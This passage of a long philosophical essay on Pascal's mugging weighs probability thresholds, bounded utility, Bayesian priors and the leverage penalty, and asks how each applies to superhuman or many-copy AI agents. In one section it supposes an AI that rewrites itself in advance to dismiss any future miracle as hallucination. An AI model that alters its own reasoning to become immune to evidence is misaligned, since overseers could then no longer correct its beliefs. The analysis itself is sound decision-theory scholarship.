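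A machine running as a trillion copies would get through 1.9 × 10²¹ deals in the same 60 years. It could expect about two to succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 85%, so the one-life argument gives it no reason to refuse. It would also have to take small risks more seriously than a person does. The commenter who raised seat belts also imagined an "Inverse Lottery", in which 10,000 people take tickets and each receives $1, except for one who must pay $20,000. Someone who ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 would take a ticket and probably gain a dollar. An agent whose copies took all the tickets would certainly lose $10,001 in total.

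These sums assume that the deals succeed or fail independently. Kosonen has pointed out that the mugger's deals don't, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. If he doesn't, a trillion copies that pay him all lose their money. So the one-life argument still applies to the mugging for an agent with many copies, but not to independent long shots, which become good investments for an agent that can take enough of them.

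A long life doesn't make long shots safe, either. In a dialogue that opens Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers humanity a toss of a heavily biased coin every fifty years. Heads means bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal accepts because the expected utility is enormous. But even if humanity takes all 20 million tosses, the chance of getting at least one head is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), so maximizing expected utility will almost certainly produce a billion years of torture. The common defense of maximizing expected utility, that it works out best in the long run, fails here. It is less clear how Monton's argument applies to an agent that cares only about total welfare, not its own life. Perhaps such an agent could say that the universe has only one history.

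### The resolution of evidence

Clatterbuck's own defence of rounding down is based on the quality of our evidence. Some small chances come from a well-tested model, such as the 1-in-38 chance that a fair roulette wheel stops on 12. Others reflect our doubt about which model is true. Nobody has a model of the world in which one mugger in a billion has magic powers, so a victim who puts the chance at 1 in a billion has little reason to prefer that figure to 1 in 10 billion, or zero. Monton calls such probabilities "amorphous".

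Clatterbuck compares evidence about probabilities to a ruler marked only in centimetres. With such a ruler, you can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but you can't reliably tell 10.4 from 10.6. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. The EA Forum post *Probabilities might be off by one percentage point* proposes its title as a rule of thumb for most real-world probabilities. By that rule, a person can't tell a probability of 1 in a million from zero, and on Clatterbuck's view is allowed to treat them alike.

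This partly answers the complaint that every threshold is arbitrary, since the evidence helps to set it. But the threshold also falls as the evidence improves. An agent that can measure probabilities down to 1 in 100 will give up saving one person for certain to take a 1% chance of saving more than 100, but not for any smaller chance. If it can measure them down to 10⁻¹⁸, it will let someone die for a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ people. With perfect evidence it would ignore no probability, however small, and would be as fanatical as any other maximizer of expected lives. The epistemic defence justifies ignoring figures an agent can't trust, but not refusing a long shot when the figures are good. It therefore doesn't explain why anyone should stop at $99 in the St Petersburg game, where everyone knows the odds.

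A superhuman agent's resolution might not improve that much. Monton says that "we aren't cognitively capable" of assigning precise probabilities to remote possibilities, and a superhuman agent might be. But Clatterbuck's argument concerns evidence, which computing power alone can't supply. If something has never happened in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. A system that observed a billion trials a second for a century would get this limit down to about 10⁻¹⁸. To assign probabilities below that, it would have to rely on a model and on its estimate of the chance that the model is wrong.

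An agent with a Solomonoff prior could still assign an exact probability to the mugger's story. But that probability would not be well supported, because a different programming language might add 30 bits to the story's description and make it a billion times less probable. So the epistemic defence may keep working for a superhuman agent longer than one would expect, if the agent can tell a precise number from a reliable one.

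### The asteroid and the billion missiles

Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and each of a billion people can fire one missile at it. Each missile has an independent 1-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody will go to the trouble of firing. But if everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile works is

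1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Rethink Priorities takes this objection from Kosonen and another philosopher, Richard Chappell. Clatterbuck concedes that rounding down looks reckless here. She replies with an idea from the philosopher Sarah Moss, that when the evidence supports a range of probabilities, an agent may choose for practical reasons which one to act on. Overestimating the missile's chances would waste a missile, while underestimating them could let the Earth be destroyed, so each person should act on a high estimate and fire.

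The trouble with this reply is that the mugger's victim is in the same position. If she underestimates the chance that he is telling the truth, 3^^^^3 people may die, and if she overestimates it, she loses five dollars. Clatterbuck thinks that rounding down is more acceptable when remote possibilities point in different directions, as they would if terrorists might steal a missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards us. The possibilities may point in different directions in the mugging too, but the victim can't rely on a rough balance between them, because with stakes this large even a slight imbalance could outweigh the five dollars.

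It seems better to apply the threshold to a whole policy. People already think about everyday risks this way. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an EA Forum discussion, gives the danger of crossing a road once without looking as perhaps 8 in a million. Someone who did it every day for 60 years would face a total risk of about 16%. The forum's *Pascal's Mugging* entry gives a similar example, a 1-in-100 risk of human extinction per century, which equals 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. An agent that decided afresh every minute might never act on that risk.

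Judging by policy works particularly well for an agent with many copies. If a billion copies of one program control the missiles, they will all reach the same decision, so the program is choosing between a 63% chance of saving the Earth and no chance. A person can't choose for everyone else. Even if she knows that all the others will fire, her missile matters only if theirs all miss. There is a 37% chance of that, so firing adds less than half a billionth to the chance of success, which is below the threshold again. Kosonen has considered a rule that adds up the chances across everyone who faces the choice, and under that rule she should fire anyway. The rule wouldn't require the mugger's victims to pay, because his magic is either real or not, and adding up the chances across all of them doesn't make it any likelier.

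It is harder to settle what belongs in a policy. The policy "Wear a seat belt, and pay anyone who claims magic powers" is quite likely to make a difference at some point, but only because of the seat belt. We could judge the two parts separately, but then we would need a reason not to judge the missiles separately too. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore either gives fanatical advice as bad as that of ordinary expected utility theory or makes the agent's preferences circular.

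### Money pumps

Rounding down can also make an agent pay for something it could have had for nothing, which Kosonen regards as a difficult challenge for the view. Suppose an agent ignores chances below 1 in a million and otherwise maximizes expected lives saved. It prefers a 1-in-500,000 chance of saving a billion people, worth 2,000 lives in expectation, to saving one person for certain.

In a variant of this case, two coins are tossed before the choice. If both land heads, the agent will save one person unless it swaps her for the long shot. If either lands tails, it will save nobody. Before the tosses, the chance that the long shot will succeed is 1 in 2 million, so the agent ignores it and wants to keep the plan of saving one person. But it can foresee that after two heads, the chance will be above the threshold again and it will swap. It therefore pays a small fee in advance to remove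 the option to swap, even though it could have kept the money and refused to swap.

Philosophers call this a money pump. It works because the agent violates Independence, the axiom that if you prefer one prospect to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. The agent could escape by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which is called resolute choice. Tarsney objects that it's hard to see why an agent's earlier preferences should overrule its present ones. A program that could bind its own later steps might find this strategy easier to follow than a person would. It would also need the strategy more, because few people ever meet anyone who would bother to set up the coins, while an agent with many adversaries could expect such offers, along with threats designed to fall just above its threshold.

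### A ceiling on utility

An agent with bounded utility takes every probability at face value, and limits how much any outcome can matter. For example, let the utility of saving n lives be

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K), where K = 10¹⁰.

Every extra life saved adds some utility, but the total never reaches 1. When n is much smaller than K, utility is almost exactly n/K, so each life adds about the same amount. The agent values saving a million people at 0.005% less than a million times the value of saving one. For a billion people, the shortfall is about 5%. In nearly all the choices that people face, this agent would act just like one that maximizes the expected number of lives saved.

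The mugger can't exploit it, though. However many lives he names, saving them is worth less than 1 unit, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving them is worth less than 10⁻³⁰ units, or 10⁻²⁰ of one life. Five dollars could do more good than that almost anywhere. This reason for refusing holds even if the agent uses exact probabilities and considers a larger set of hypotheses, because expected utilities converge when utility is bounded. However, Kosonen's introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* warns that a very high bound can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical. If K were 10⁴⁰, the mugger's offer could be worth as much as 10¹⁰ lives, and the agent would pay.

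A curve that flattens out also resembles the way people feel about large numbers. Hardly anyone is more upset by the thought of 10³⁰ deaths than by 10¹². Beckstead and Thomas cite research showing that people's intuitions are very unreliable when the options involve large numbers of people. If that is why a ceiling seems reasonable, giving one to a superhuman agent would copy a human failing into a machine that didn't have it. A better defence would be that the value of saving each additional life really does shrink towards zero, but that is a substantial ethical claim that utilitarians, among others, reject.

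An agent responsible for far more lives than any person would often be on the flat part of the curve. Suppose it is certain to save 10¹² lives. Its utility is then 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below the ceiling. Now suppose it could save 10³⁰ lives instead, with a 10⁻⁴³ risk of losing everyone. The extra lives can add at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to its expected utility, while the risk lowers it by about 10⁻⁴³. The agent therefore turns down the chance to save a million trillion times as many lives to avoid a risk too small for anyone to detect. If a program stored its utilities to the usual sixteen figures, its utility would round to exactly 1 after it had saved only about 400 billion people, and saving more would add nothing.

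A floor on utility has a worse effect. If the same curve measures lives lost, an agent facing 10¹² certain deaths would accept 10³⁰ near-certain deaths in exchange for a 10⁻⁴³ chance of saving everyone. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, because an extra year of a bad life seems no less bad when it follows many others.

The agent's choices may also depend on lives that it can't affect. If utility depends on how many good lives there are anywhere, and distant galaxies already contain 10¹² of them, then saving people here hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations lived badly and someone falsified the records. Suppose there have been 10¹² good lives if the records are true, and almost none if they are false. The agent must choose between an action that saves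 a million people if the records are true and one that saves ten people if they are false. Under the formula above, it will choose to save the ten if the probability that the records are false is more than about 4 × 10⁻³⁹.

So capping the stakes doesn't stop an agent from pursuing long shots. An agent with bounded utility that believes things are going well will concentrate on improbable worlds where they are going badly, because those are the only worlds where it can do much good by its own measure. A superhuman agent would find many such worlds, which someone who considers only a few hypotheses would rarely notice.

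### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no theory can avoid every problem of this kind. In their example, you are about to die, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each swap looks worth taking because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

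Beckstead and Thomas use "reckless" for roughly what others call a fanatical theory. A theory is timid if, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for even a tiny drop in probability. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize always makes the next small drop worthwhile. A chain of such swaps leads from a ticket that is certain to win to one with any probability above zero, however small. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. A theory that isn't timid can avoid this only by denying that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Every theory is therefore reckless, timid or non-transitive.

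Unbounded expected utility is reckless. Capping utility and ignoring tiny probabilities are both timid, but they fail at different points in the series of swaps. An agent with the utility curve above, applied to years of happy life, would accept eleven swaps. It would end with a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years and turn down the twelfth swap, which offers a trillion years at 98.8%. This seems a sensible place to stop, though it is odd to refuse ten times as much life for a 0.1% cut in the odds. An agent that valued all years equally and ignored chances below 1 in a million would accept 13,808 swaps before refusing one, and by then it would almost certainly die that night. With a threshold of 10⁻³⁰, it would accept all 50,000. Ignoring tiny probabilities prevents only the last stages of recklessness, and how much it prevents depends on the threshold.

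Timidity is also hard to defend in less exotic cases. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. That offer would be hard to refuse. She then offers to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. After a thousand such improvements, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Under a timid theory, some ticket of this kind is no better than the original, so at least one of the improvements must have been a mistake, but it's hard to see which.

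More intelligence doesn't help an agent escape the trilemma, because it is a matter of logic. But people can live with it more easily, because nobody will ever offer us 50,000 such swaps, and someone who accepted the first few and then walked away would probably never have to explain where she stopped or why.

### Tarsney's permissive conclusion

Tarsney finds serious arguments both for and against fanaticism. The argument for it that he takes most seriously uses a lottery with a million equally likely tickets. Suppose that adding 1,000 happy people to a poor world would make it better than some guaranteed good outcome. If each ticket adds a different 1,000 people to the poor world, every ticket beats the guaranteed outcome. Now suppose that one ticket adds all billion people and the others add no one. Each person still has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so if only individuals' prospects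 matter, the new lottery is as good as the old one and also beats the guaranteed outcome. The same reasoning works for any number of tickets.

Tarsney denies that only individuals' prospects matter. He imagines that humanity must escape a black hole and can build only one of two spacecraft, each with an even chance of working. One works only if the universe is full of other civilizations, and the other only if we are alone. Everyone's chances are the same either way, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to choose the craft that works if we are alone, because intelligent life will then very probably survive somewhere.

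His main argument against fanaticism is also a money pump. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version. An agent holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives, with one extra life added to every prize. Once it learns which prize it has won, it will pay $100 to swap the prize for a ticket to the ordinary game, because a fanatic prefers that game to any finite prize. Foreseeing this, it pays $50 beforehand to keep its original ticket, which it could have kept for free.

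Tarsney also argues against anti-fanaticism, at least in its general form. In real choices, one option often makes things slightly better whatever happens, while the other slightly shifts the odds between a very good outcome and a very bad one. Choices between a certainty and a long shot are rare. Someone who dislikes fanaticism might want a rule that always favours the sure improvement when the shift in odds is small enough, say 1 in a billion, whatever the stakes.

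Suppose there are a billion equally likely tickets, each of which saves a billion people. The agent can make a series of trades, each of which adds one person to the number saved on every ticket but subtracts a billion from the number saved on one ticket, a different one each time. The rule favours every trade. But after a billion trades, every ticket has gained and lost a billion people, so the agent is back where it started. If it paid a penny for each trade, it has lost $10 million. A person could follow this rule all her life without harm, because nobody lives long enough to make a billion considered trades. A program making a million trades a second would finish them in about 17 minutes.

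Bounded utility avoids the circle only because it doesn't always favour the sure improvement. An agent that expects a wonderful future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a thousand people for certain, because a thousand lives add almost no utility to a world already near the ceiling. Tail discounting doesn't always favour the sure improvement either. If the risk of extinction is, say, 20%, it is too high to be discounted as part of the tail, so the agent gives a tiny reduction in that risk full weight.

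Tarsney concludes that a rational agent may maximize any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, or leave some of its preferences unsettled. It cannot be fanatical without limit, and it cannot always put sure improvements ahead of small shifts in probability. Within these constraints it can come very close to fanaticism, for instance by valuing every life equally until the numbers become incomprehensibly large.

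In practice, he thinks, the choice is narrower. We are very unsure how much welfare the world contains, counting past people, animals and perhaps aliens. When this uncertainty is large and has the right shape, an option with a higher expected value often gives a better chance of reaching any given total, and then even a cautious agent should take it. As a rough guide, a long shot with a big enough prize beats a sure gain in this way if its probability is greater than the gain divided by the spread of the uncertainty. If we are unsure of the total by about a billion lives, a long shot needs a probability above 1 in a billion to beat saving one person. The mugger's offer, at 10⁻³⁰, is far below that. An agent that knew enough to be unsure by only a million lives would need a probability above 1 in a million, so in this respect its greater knowledge would let it refuse more long shots than we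 can.

How high to set the ceiling is still up to the agent. A person can leave hers vague because her choices will never come near it. Someone designing an explicit expected utility maximizer would have to pick a number for K, and in the ordinary choices they could test, the maximizer would behave much the same whether K was 10¹⁰ or 10⁴⁰.

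## Can an agent refuse to believe huge claims until it sees evidence?

Rounding down and capping utility change how an agent acts on its beliefs. The mugger's victim could instead change the beliefs themselves. Most people think that the bigger a promise is, the less they should believe it, and Bostrom's Pascal relied on this when he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres to give away. If a promise's credibility falls at least as fast as its size grows, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, though he could still persuade the victim with evidence. But she needs a reason to think that credibility falls that fast, other than wanting to keep her five dollars.

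### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky put the maxim into mathematical form in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was arguing against donors who choose whichever charity has the highest estimated impact, however rough the estimate. He preferred the method of a beer-rating site that gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one real five-star review scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred such reviews scores 4.88.

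For the mugging, Karnofsky starts with a prior for how much good your actions do, based on your experience of life. He makes it a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a variance of s². Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with an error of variance e². Bayes's theorem gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate:

adjusted value = X·s² ÷ (s² + e²)

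If e stays the same while X grows, the adjusted value grows too. But the mugger's figure is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or 2X, so Karnofsky sets e equal to X:

adjusted value = X·s² ÷ (s² + X²)

When s is 1, a claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1 million about 0.000001. A threat to one person therefore carries more weight than a threat to a hundred. A more accurate agent would discount claims less. If its errors were a hundredth the size of its estimates, the adjusted value would peak at a claim of 100 instead of 1, but it would still fall towards zero as claims grew beyond that.

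The result depends on the bell curve's thin tails, where probability falls extremely fast with distance from the mean. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, calculates that a value ten standard deviations out is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. The mugger's word is very weak evidence by comparison, since an estimate of X with an error as large as X favours a true value of X over zero by a factor of only 1.65. In this model, his claim remains very improbable because the prior had almost ruled it out before he spoke.

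Kaas's complaint about thin tails is a good one, although Kaas was defending charities that try to prevent human extinction, and one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for the essay. Kaas cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a bell curve, the chance that a charity is even seven standard deviations above average is one in hundreds of billions. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the GiveWell essay, accepted the general idea of adjusting estimates but denied that a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, fits the mugging.

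A prior can make huge claims too improbable to believe on a bare promise, but still probable enough to believe on good evidence. In one of Kaas's examples, a claim 100 times larger is 1,000 times less probable. Karnofsky thinks the crucial test is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. A Solomonoff prior fails this test because a short program can produce 3^^^^3. A person's beliefs may pass it only because she never thinks of the most extreme hypotheses, and her experience gives her little evidence about them. As Kaas says, someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere shouldn't conclude that the chance of a black one in the southern hemisphere is one in a million.

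*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld makes a related suggestion, that Pascal allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. In Karnofsky's model, allowing for mistakes works because the prior already makes enormous values nearly impossible. Karnofsky would rather trust his brain's sense of what is plausible than write down an explicit prior, but the programmer of an explicit expected utility maximizer has to write one down.

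### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doubting the mugger that doesn't depend on anyone's experience of life. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. If a million people depend on one person's choice, someone who doesn't yet know which of these people she is should put the odds at about a million to one against her being the chooser.

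*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the argument more precise. Suppose we call people responsible for an event only if it depends on no more than ten people's decisions, and suppose that no more than ten such events settle anyone's fate. Then at most 10 × 10 = 100 people are responsible for each person's fate. In a population of N, there are at most 100N pairs of a responsible person and a dependant. Someone responsible for X people takes up X of those pairs, so at most 100N ÷ X people can each be responsible for X people. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100 ÷ X chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

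Let p be the probability, based on the length of its description, that the world contains a mugger who can and will do what he says. The expected number of lives saved by paying him is then at most

p × (100 ÷ X) × X = 100p.

X cancels, so the offer is worth the same whatever number he names. If p is 10⁻²⁰, paying saves at most 10⁻¹⁸ of a life.

The p is essential because without it the mugging can still work. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who puts the chance of saving 3^^^3 people at exactly 1 in 3^^^3. She expects to save one life for $5, which is a bargain, and then haggles. The mugger agrees to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. She still expects to save one life, since she considers the smaller claim 500 times as likely. Without p, each possible value of X would also contribute the same amount to her expected utility, making the total infinite. When p falls with description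 length, as in the Solomonoff prior, the total should converge.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability of a promise should fall exactly in proportion to the reward. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can always promise enough to make paying worthwhile. If it falls faster, a victim who refuses to pay $20 at once may still agree to pay a penny 2,000 times. But a proportional penalty has the same weakness if she judges each request separately, because every promise then has the same expected value, 100p, whether it costs her a penny or $20. To avoid this, she would have to treat the whole series as one offer. Hanson's counting argument is a better reason for a proportional penalty.

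The counting argument works only in a finite world. If the people in an infinite universe are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first person can be responsible for the first million people, the second for the next million, and so on. Everyone is then responsible for a million people, and nobody depends on more than one person. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble arises only with infinity, infinity may be the problem. But an agent that gives some probability to an infinite universe still needs another reason to refuse.

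### Evidence that can never be enough

Yudkowsky uses "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for a person without magic, to describe a victim whose prior for a claim is so low that no evidence could convince her of it. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), and she puts the chance at one in a googolplex. A gap then tears open in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. She now accepts that the mugger has magical powers, but she still won't believe that he will save a googolplex of people.

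Given her prior, she is right. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To believe the mugger, she would need a ratio of about a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could supply at most 10^(10^26) to one, a generous limit that is still far too low. Whatever she sees, a hallucination caused by her neurons accidentally rearranging themselves will always be more probable than the mugger's claim.

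A superhuman agent couldn't gather enough evidence either. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a machine used every one of them to record an observation as reliable as those in Yudkowsky's estimate, it would still fall short of the evidence it needed by a factor of more than a billion billion.

The same prior would interfere with science. Later in the story, a colleague at a physics institute shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The victim calculates that, if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers that support a googolplex of people. We could affect all of those people, because they will never exist if we destroy ourselves first. Using the prior, she concludes that the equations must be wrong.

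She could apply the leverage penalty less stubbornly. Suppose she gives the mugger's claim to save 3^^^3 people a probability of 1 in 3^^^3, and seeing him tear open the sky makes it a billion times more likely. She now expects paying to save a billion lives, so she pays, though she still feels sure that he is lying. (This leaves out p, which might be small enough to change her mind.) Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than ignoring the sky, since her behaviour is at least proportional to the evidence. But he is uneasy about it, because she still gives the mugger's honesty a probability of only about a billion in 3^^^3. Suppose the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth, a new comet will appear on Tuesday. Most people who had just watched him tear open the sky would bet on the comet at long enough odds, but she would see no reason to.

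### The size of the known universe

The penalty does much less harm when the stakes are no larger than the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we could reach might one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸, or 1 in 2²²⁶, so 226 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds. Anyone who tosses a coin 226 times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence that was equally improbable beforehand.

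Our eyes send the brain around a megabit a second. If only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life include views like the one from your window, looking out of the window should convince you that you live on Earth. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make humanity's chance of affecting global warming one in hundreds of billions or even trillions, because so many future people are at stake. But it takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a trillion.

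The argument assumes that the view from the window is real. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that later civilizations run simulations of their ancestors. If there were 10²⁰ simulated views for every real one, your probable influence on the future would be much smaller. This is speculation for a person, but a program that others can copy and rerun knows that they can show its copies any scene they like. If its testers stage a torn sky a thousand times for every real one, then seeing a torn sky can't make the program more than about 0.1% confident that the sky is real, however vivid it looks. So even a very intelligent agent may be closer to the Muggle's position than a person is.

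### "You turned into a cat"

Yudkowsky thinks he would react differently from either version of the victim. In his imagined encounter, he refuses to pay at first. After the sky tears open, he hands over the five dollars and offers to listen to any explanation of how he got the probability so wrong. He decides that his prior was a mistake, rather than multiplying it by the strength of the evidence.

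It is often sensible to question your prior after seeing strong evidence against it. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then see evidence that favours it by ten billion to one. Ordinary updating would raise the probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. But if your prior was sound, you should see such misleading evidence only about once in ten billion days, so it is much more likely that you got the prior wrong or overrated the evidence. Yudkowsky had made a similar criticism in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior is centred on 0 and the estimate on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the formula gives 5, which is five standard deviations from both. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who got this result should notice their confusion, since the prior and the evidence couldn't both be right.

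An ideal Bayesian would never revise a prior in this way. Yudkowsky's excuse is that he isn't logically omniscient, meaning he doesn't know everything that follows from his beliefs. A mathematician might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a lemma that obviously implies it and raise it to 91%. The theorem followed from her axioms all along, but she hadn't worked that out. Similarly, Yudkowsky might realize from the torn sky that he had reasoned badly about what was improbable. He says that only a logically incoherent agent could make this excuse.

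The mugger replies by asking Yudkowsky to imagine the torn sky without producing it. If you put the chance of ever seeing it at 10⁻¹², and would then give the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of telling the truth, the chance of both is 10⁻¹⁵. Your present probability that he is telling the truth can't be lower than that, and 10⁻¹⁵ multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives is easily enough to make you pay. Kaas has a similar test, using a magic coin that always lands heads if the mugger is honest and is otherwise fair. If 60 heads in a row would leave you undecided, your prior must be about 2⁻⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸.

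Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem example, in which the mathematician changed her mind just by thinking of the lemma. A person might reasonably say she doesn't know what she would believe if the sky tore open. This defense is weaker for a program, which could run a copy of itself on a simulated torn sky and check what the copy believes.

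### An agent that foresees its own revision

Another objection is that an AI able to foresee such a revision would try to prevent it. Suppose the AI gives the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and applies the leverage penalty. It then estimates that staying open to persuasion could save at most about 10⁻¹⁸ of a life. It also thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance that someone will feed its sensors a fake torn sky and then ask it to give up the Earth. With eight billion people at stake, the expected loss is 10⁻¹² × 8 × 10⁹ = 0.008 lives. By its own estimate, the AI would therefore do better to rewrite itself now to treat any torn sky as a hallucination.

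An agent might decline to rewrite itself to resist being persuaded by a miracle because it accepts that its prior could be mistaken. But if it gives that possibility any ordinary probability, even 10⁻¹⁵, it has to multiply that probability by the 3^^^^3 lives the mugger says are at stake, and it gives in without seeing a miracle. Humans avoid this dilemma because they can't reliably predict how a miracle would change their minds, and they couldn't rewrite themselves to resist the change even if they could predict it. Revising the prior after seeing a miracle is a reasonable policy for humans largely because of these two limits, and a superhuman agent might have neither.

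A ceiling on utility gives the behaviour Yudkowsky wants while letting the agent update in the ordinary way. If no outcome is worth more than 10¹⁰ lives, the agent refuses while the chance that the mugger is honest is only 10⁻¹⁵. Once the sky has torn and the chance has risen to 1 in 1,000, paying could be worth up to 10 million lives, so the agent pays. The ceiling still has its other drawbacks.

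### Paperclips

Hanson's argument assumes that you might have been any of the people at stake. It is harder to apply to a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that values only paperclips. If the mugger offers it 3^^^^3 paperclips, the machine may be the only decision-maker involved. It then has no reason to be surprised that the choice is its own rather than a paperclip's, so counting decision-makers produces no penalty.

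Yudkowsky replies by counting causal nodes, which are all the points in a network of causes and effects, whether or not they are agents. In any finite network, at most about 100 in 3^^^^3 nodes can have a unique influence over 3^^^^3 others. This version would also cover a mugger who offers one person a pleasure 3^^^^3 times as intense as any before, since a brain or computer would presumably need an enormous number of parts to feel it.

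But the machine knows it is not a paperclip, because paperclips don't know anything. If it can count this as evidence, its odds of being the decision-maker rise by a factor of about 3^^^^3, which cancels the penalty. The same problem arises with people. One commenter imagined a world with vast numbers of happy simulated beings, each of whom sees a sign saying it is in a simulation. Anyone who sees no sign knows she isn't one of them. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem. He wondered whether seeing no sign might also be evidence against living in a world where nearly everyone sees one, which would restore the penalty.

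He had already sketched a picture of reality that would justify counting nodes. Each possible universe gets an amount of reality that depends on the length of its program, and this amount is divided equally among its nodes. This brings back some of the trouble with penalizing hypotheses for memory. A universe with 10⁸⁰ atoms would give each of us about 10²³ times less reality than one that contained only our solar system and a painted backdrop of galaxies. Describing the backdrop might take more than 77 extra bits, which would be enough to favor real galaxies again, but no such correction could offset dividing a universe's reality among 3^^^^3 nodes.

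Nobody has settled how to reason from one's own place in the world, and Kaas points out that this uncertainty is enough to make the mugging work again. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the leverage penalty is correct. If the penalty is wrong, the mugger's offer is worth p × 3^^^^3 lives, and 1% of that is still unimaginably large. The penalty therefore protects the agent only if the agent is almost perfectly certain of a disputed theory. People rarely notice this because they tend to pick a theory and reason as if it were true. A superhuman agent that assigned some probability to each of many theories would have to count the ones without the penalty.

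### Choosing a prior for its consequences

Some later defenders of a sceptical prior assume it from the outset instead of deriving it from a theory. They treat a hypothesis as less probable in proportion to how much it would let them affect, and they give zero probability to hypotheses in which they can affect infinitely much. Critics call this dogmatic and suspect motivated reasoning. Kaas thinks a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a preference for the decisions it leads to.

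The defenders reply that we all do something similar when we learn from experience. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. If you started out thinking that every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable, you should still give the next toss a 50% chance of being tails. To expect heads, you have to assume that simple patterns are more probable than complicated ones. Justifying this assumption, known as Occam's razor, by its past success would be circular. We accept it because we couldn't make sensible decisions otherwise, and the defenders think a sceptical prior deserves the same treatment. They add that a sceptical prior still allows reasonable long shots. For example, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election among a million people can take into account the benefit to all of them.

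Unlike Occam's razor, a prior that penalizes large effects on whatever an agent values depends on what the agent wants, so two agents with the same evidence could reach different conclusions about physics. An agent that cared about how many people exist would have to reject the dark energy equations, while one that cared only about preserving a particular painting could accept them. If someone reprogrammed the second agent to care about people, it would have to reject the equations too.

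## Does a policy of refusing muggers hold up against many adversaries?

The answers so far treat the mugger's demand as a single event. Many people would say instead that anyone who pays one mugger will soon meet more, so it is best to refuse them all, whatever they threaten. The commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* feared that once word gets around, "the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes." A victim can follow this policy of refusal without knowing how likely any particular mugger is to be telling the truth. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms for hostages reason in much the same way.

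### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a threat costs the threatener c to make and earns him d if the victim pays, which she does with probability q. On average he earns qd, so the threat is worth making when

qd > c.

The victim controls q. If she can bring it below c ÷ d, anyone who makes threats for money has no reason to threaten her.

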